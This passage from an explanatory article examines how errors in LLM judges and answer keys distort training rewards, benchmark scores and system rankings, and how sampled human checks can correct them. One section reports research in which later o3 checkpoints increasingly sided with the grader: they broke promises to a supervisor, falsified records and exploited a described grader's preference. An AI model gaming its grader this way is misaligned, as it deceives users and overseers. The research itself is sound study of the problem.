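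Seeing the source didn't guarantee useful feedback either. Feedback from the judge in the table, Gemini 2.5 Flash, slightly harmed results in mathematics even when the judge could see the problem. When the researchers replaced it with Claude Haiku 4.5, feedback given with the source improved results on all three tasks by 6 to 16 points, while feedback given without it lowered them. A developer can check for harmful feedback by comparing the number of correct details that revision breaks with the number of errors it fixes.

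### Learning to side with the grader

Training makes rewarded outputs more common, so a model could exploit a judge's errors without representing that a judge exists. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) investigated whether models also learn to reason about what their grader rewards. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training.

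This habit is hard to detect when the grader rewards what the developer wants. The researchers therefore made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these two demands. If a model follows the grader, the copies should behave differently.

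In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. A version from early in training broke it 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a version from late in training, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A test in which the model could falsify records showed a similar pattern.

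The researchers also used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, though the increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less.

To check the method, they applied it to a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests for reward. On one style choice, that model's average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The method worked less well on a model that the researchers had trained to please users. This model still slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests, and the researchers think it had learned its preference poorly.

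A model with this habit might exploit a judge's blind spot the first time it recognises one, without trial and error. In an example from the researchers' shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a user asked for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4. The researchers chose this example as an illustration, so it isn't evidence of how often models do this.

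The habit would also make the damage from a bad answer key harder to repair. Correcting the key might change only the model's estimate of what the grader rewards, and the model could ignore the user again under another faulty grader.

The study didn't vary the grader's accuracy during o3's training, so it can't show that wrong verdicts caused the change. A perfect grader would also reward a model for working out the grading criteria.

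## How reference errors distort scores and rankings

Developers use a judge's verdicts to decide which system is better, even when nobody trains a system on them. A judge that makes mistakes can still rank two systems correctly if it makes the same kinds of mistake equally often on both. But its mistakes often differ between systems, because one system words its answers more like the reference or repeats the reference's errors.

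### From true accuracy to observed score

A system's observed score S, the share of its answers that the judge accepts, follows the same formula as the expected reward in training. With true accuracy p, false-acceptance rate a and false-rejection rate b, it is

S = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a.

Suppose two systems are right 80% and 70% of the time, and a judge accepts 5% of wrong answers (a = 0.05) and rejects 10% of right ones (b = 0.10). The better system scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 73%, and the other scores 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 64.5%. The judge ranks them correctly, but the gap shrinks from 10 points to 8.5 because each extra point of accuracy adds only J = 1 − a − b = 0.85 points to the score.

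For a system with true accuracy p, false acceptances at rate a add (1 − p)a to the score, and false rejections at rate b remove pb. The two errors cancel out when p = a/(a + b), so systems below that accuracy score too high and systems above it score too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lenient judge with a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. The errors then cancel out at 75% accuracy, and all gaps between systems shrink to 60% of their true size.

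Now suppose the better system words its answers differently from the answer key, so the judge rejects 25% of its correct answers but still 10% of the other system's. The better system's score falls to 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 61%, and it ranks below a system that is 10 points less accurate. Any false-rejection rate above about 21% for the better system would reverse the order. The yes-or-no judge that Feng and colleagues tested rejected 20% of correct answers on average, so a judge doesn't have to be unusually bad for this to happen.

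False acceptances can also reverse the ranking. If the weaker system often makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the answer key, the judge might accept 35% of its wrong answers. The weaker system would then score 73.5%, just ahead of the better system's original 73%.

### When a system is better than its reference

The rates a and b can also change as a system improves. Suppose an answer key has 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and the judge accepts exactly the answers that match it. A developer replaces an older system with a newer one that correctly answers all 50 questions where the key is wrong.

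| | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers where the key is right (950 questions) | 940 | 940 |
| Correct answers where the key is wrong (50 questions) | 10 | 50 |
| Answers that repeat the key's mistake | 20 | 0 |
| True accuracy | 95% | 99% |
| Observed score | 96% | 94% |

A four-point improvement looks like a two-point decline. A perfect system would score 95%, and a system can score higher only by repeating the key's mistakes. This ceiling hardly matters for a system that is right half the time. For a strong system, many of the remaining gains are on questions where the key is wrong, so the false-rejection rate rises as the system improves.

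Translation metrics have a similar ceiling, because a reference normally gets top marks when compared with itself. A candidate that corrects a mistake in the reference can therefore only lose marks. Kim and colleagues describe RESUME, a 2024 proposal by Noh and colleagues that subtracts a baseline for the reference from the candidate's score. If a judge gives the reference 85 and the candidate 90, the candidate gets +5, which shows that it is better. The method needs a way to measure the reference's quality other than comparing the reference with itself.

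It is harder to show how much ordinary mistakes in references lower the scores of good translations. Kim and colleagues tried to measure this with WMT's 2024 English–German test, which has two human translations of each segment. They treated one as the candidate and the other as the reference, and kept the 288 segments where annotators had found no error in the candidate. The reference was also error-free in 73 of these and flawed in the other 215. Average chrF was 59.9 with the error-free references and 52.2 with the flawed ones, and the xCOMET scores were 0.961 and 0.910.

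But COMETKiwi, which never receives the reference, fell from 0.963 to 0.895. The segments with flawed references evidently differed in other ways, perhaps because they were harder to translate, so the test can't show how much of the drop the flaws caused. Kim and colleagues also report that chrF's correlation with human ratings turned negative on the flawed group, but this is hard to interpret because every candidate in the test had no marked errors and so should have had the same perfect rating.

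### How damaged references reorder systems

Kim and colleagues also measured the effect on rankings. They used each metric to rank nine translation systems, first with clean references and then with damaged ones, and counted how many of the 36 pairs of systems changed order. The table gives the counts for German, Chinese and Korean.

| Metric | Names swapped | References in a third language |
|---|---|---|
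| chrF | 7, 8, 6 | 0, 0, 1 |
| BERTScore | 6, 7, 5 | 1, 0, 1 |
| UniTE | 4, 5, 4 | 3, 4, 3 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 2, 3, 2 | 3, 4, 3 |
| MetricX-24-XXL | 2, 3, 1 | 3, 3, 4 |

The other five kinds of damage reversed at most two pairs. Typing errors in the references lowered chrF scores by 20 points on average, but a loss that affects all systems about equally leaves the ranking nearly unchanged.

The eight reversals for chrF probably overestimate the effect of errors in real references. They come from the same swapped names that raised chrF scores by an implausible 43 points, and wrong names made up at most 15% of the errors annotators marked in real references. Kim and colleagues conclude that the damage changes which system a metric ranks first, but their published counts don't show whether any reversed pair included the top system. The newest learned metrics reversed one to three pairs when names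 changed, which could still matter to a developer choosing between two similar systems.

### Why a high correlation can hide the problem

Meta-evaluation should detect metrics that misrank systems, but the usual test includes many easy comparisons. According to Dai and colleagues, researchers calculate a system-level correlation by averaging each system's metric scores and human ratings over all the texts, then correlating the two lists of averages. Early tests of summarisation metrics were even easier because they checked whether a metric could tell human summaries from machine ones.

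Suppose a test has ten systems that form five closely matched pairs, with large gaps between the pairs. Of the 45 possible comparisons, 40 are easy and five are close. A metric that gets every easy comparison right and guesses on the close ones has an expected Kendall's τ of 40/45 = 0.89. Despite this high correlation, the metric is useless for deciding whether a small change has improved a system.

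*The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in popular tests of chatbots. In AlpacaEval, for example, a language model compares a system's answers to 805 prompts with reference answers from an early version of GPT-4 Turbo, and the score is the share of comparisons the system wins. The reference answers are not necessarily correct. The researchers compared the tests' rankings with those of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, and then recalculated τ using only pairs of systems with similar scores.

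| Test | All pairs | Less than 5 points apart | Less than 2 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| MixEval-Hard | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.08 |

A τ of 0.20 means that AlpacaEval agreed with Chatbot Arena on the order of only about 60% of the closest pairs. Recent papers typically report improvements of about two points on these tests. Some of the disagreement must come from Chatbot Arena, whose own ranking is least certain for closely matched systems, so 0.20 probably understates AlpacaEval's accuracy. But a developer can't treat a two-point gain as evidence of progress just because the overall correlation is 0.87.

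The choice of a single opponent may add to the problem. If the opponent is much better than both systems under test, both lose nearly every comparison and the scores can't separate them. Xu, Gaur and colleagues tested for this effect by using 55,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena to rank models only by their results against one fixed opponent. The correlation with the official ranking was between 0.40 and 0.58, depending on the opponent, and was lowest for the model that AlpacaEval uses. Some of the disagreement is noise, because each of these rankings used at most 7,387 votes, spread over many models.

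Using several rivals helped in WildBench, which averages the results against three models. For pairs less than two points apart, the average had a τ of 0.46, while none of the three rivals alone had a τ above zero. But this test had only 21 models and required three times as many comparisons as using one rival. Using several rivals in AlpacaEval without increasing the number of comparisons didn't consistently improve the results.

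Translation metrics have the same weakness. *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (2024) found that they miss fine differences, especially between translations that are all good and similar in quality. WMT's organisers have made their tests harder because translation systems have improved. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) describes a method for selecting difficult texts, which should widen the gaps between strong systems.

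Meta-evaluation can also fail when the human raters rely on the same references as the judge. In the example of the 100 hospital notes, 20 references have "March" where the Spanish has "mayo". If a new system translates all 100 notes correctly, a judge that compares the English sentences rejects the 20 translations with "May", and so do raters who can't read Spanish and work from the same references. They agree with the judge on every note, but both are wrong on 20. Only raters who read the Spanish would reveal the problem.

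### Correcting a score from a checked sample

If people can check some outputs against the source, the score formula also works in reverse:

1. Draw a random sample of the system's outputs, for example 200.
2. Have people who can read the source mark each output right or wrong, without seeing the reference or the judge's verdict.
3. Estimate a as the share of wrong outputs that the judge accepted, and b as the share of right outputs that it rejected.
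4. Calculate p = (S − a) ÷ (1 − a − b), where S is the judge's score on the full set.

Suppose the people find that 160 outputs are right and 40 are wrong, and that the judge rejected 16 of the right ones and accepted 2 of the wrong ones. Then b is 16/160 = 0.10 and a is 2/40 = 0.05. If the observed score is 73%, the true accuracy is (0.73 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85 = 80%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to language-model judges.

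The people had already found that 160 of the 200 outputs (80%) were right, so it may seem pointless to involve the judge at all. The possible benefit is precision, since a judge can cheaply grade thousands of outputs that nobody has time to check. Lee, Zeng and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected score:

Var(p) = [S(1 − S)/n + (1 − p)²a(1 − a)/m₀ + p²b(1 − b)/m₁] ÷ (1 − a − b)².

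Here n is the number of outputs that only the judge graded, m₀ is the number of wrong outputs in the checked sample, and m₁ is the number of right ones. The three terms in the numerator come from the uncertainty in S, a and b, respectively. The denominator is J², so the uncertainty grows rapidly as a + b approaches 1.

With 10,000 judged outputs and the 200 checked ones, the 95% margin of error in the example is 4.8 percentage points. The 200 human verdicts alone give a margin of 5.5 points, so adding 10,000 verdicts from a fairly good judge narrows it only slightly. If a and b were both 0.40, the margin with the judge would be 34 points, and the human verdicts alone would give a much more precise estimate.

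Their formula implies that, for a judge with equal error rates, the correction can beat human checks alone only if both rates are below about 15%, no matter how many outputs the judge grades. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 was close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval.

### Getting more from the same checks

Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the checked sample. It starts with the judge's average on the full set and adds the average difference between the human and judge verdicts in the sample. A refined version, PPI++, instead starts with the human verdicts:

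p = H + λ(S − S_c),

where H is the share of checked outputs that people marked right, S_c is the judge's score on those same outputs, and λ is a weight that the method chooses to minimise the variance.

Suppose the sample was slightly easy, so that people marked 82% of it right and the judge accepted 75% of it, compared with 73% of the full set. The judge's lower acceptance rate on the full set suggests that 82% is too high. With a λ of 0.69, which suits a judge with a = 0.05 and b = 0.10, the estimate is 82 − 0.69 × (75 − 73) = 80.6%. For a judge that can hardly tell right answers from wrong ones, λ is close to zero and the estimate stays close to the human result.

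The table gives approximate 95% margins of error for a system that is right 80% of the time, with 200 checked outputs and 10,000 judged ones.

| Method | a = 0.05, b = 0.10 | a = 0.40, b = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Human checks alone | 5.5 points | 5.5 points |
| Correction by error rates | 4.8 points | 34 points |
| PPI++ | 3.6 points | 5.5 points |

The error-rate correction uses the sample only to estimate a and b, while PPI++ also uses the share of correct outputs in the sample. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the conditions under which methods like PPI++ have lower variance than the error-rate correction.

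PPI++ needs a checked sample that represents the full set. If the developers reuse an old sample on which the system was right only 60% of the time, PPI++ will pull the estimate towards 60%. The correction by error rates would still be right on average in a large sample, provided a and b hadn't changed. Lee, Zeng and colleagues prefer it for this reason, but a and b may change if the new outputs differ in accuracy and are also harder to judge.

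*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes another method, constrained maximum likelihood. It chooses the values of p, a and b that make the human and judge verdicts most probable, but restricts a and b to ranges estimated from the checked sample. With 16 false rejections among 160 right outputs, for example, b would have to lie between roughly 8% and 13%. These limits prevent implausible estimates when there are few checks. They also introduce some bias, because each range is a 75% interval and will sometimes exclude the true rate.

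In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot responses, this method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods, including PPI++. Estimating separate rates for outputs on which the judge was more and less confident reduced it by up to about 30%. These reductions lower the typical error by at most about 5% and 16%, because the mean squared error squares each error. The gains were largest when there were few human labels, but the method still depends on those labels being right.

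### Why each system needs its own error rates

Correcting every system's score with the same error rates can misrank systems when the judge's error rates differ between them. In the earlier example, the judge rejected 25% of the better system's correct answers and gave the system a score of 61%. Correcting that score with the judge's error rates on this system gives (0.61 − 0.05) ÷ 0.70 = 80%. Using the judge's error rates on the other system gives (0.61 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85 = 66%, which puts the better system 4 points behind, slightly worse than the 3.5-point deficit in the raw scores.

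In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found the same failure with real models. Mistral Large judged Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to mathematics and biology questions from MMLU-Pro. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
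| Corrected with shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++ with separate samples | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, J (1 − a − b) was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Using the same error rates for both models turned a small lead into a 33-point deficit, and the true value was well outside the interval. Using separate rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction right but overestimated the lead, and its interval narrowly missed the true value.

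Fiedler recommends measuring J for each system and not sharing error rates between systems if the values clearly differ. But similar values don't make sharing safe. In mathematics, the difference in J was small enough to be chance, yet correcting with shared error rates still gave worse results than the raw scores. Two systems can also have the same J but different error rates. If a is 0.05 and b is 0.25 for one system, and the reverse for another, J is 0.70 for both. If both systems are right 80% of the time, the first scores 61% and the second scores 81%.

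Comparing systems on separate samples requires many checks. If two systems like those in the first example each get 200 checks on independent samples, PPI++ gives a margin of error of about 5 points on the difference between them. That is small enough to confirm a 10-point lead but not a 2-point one.
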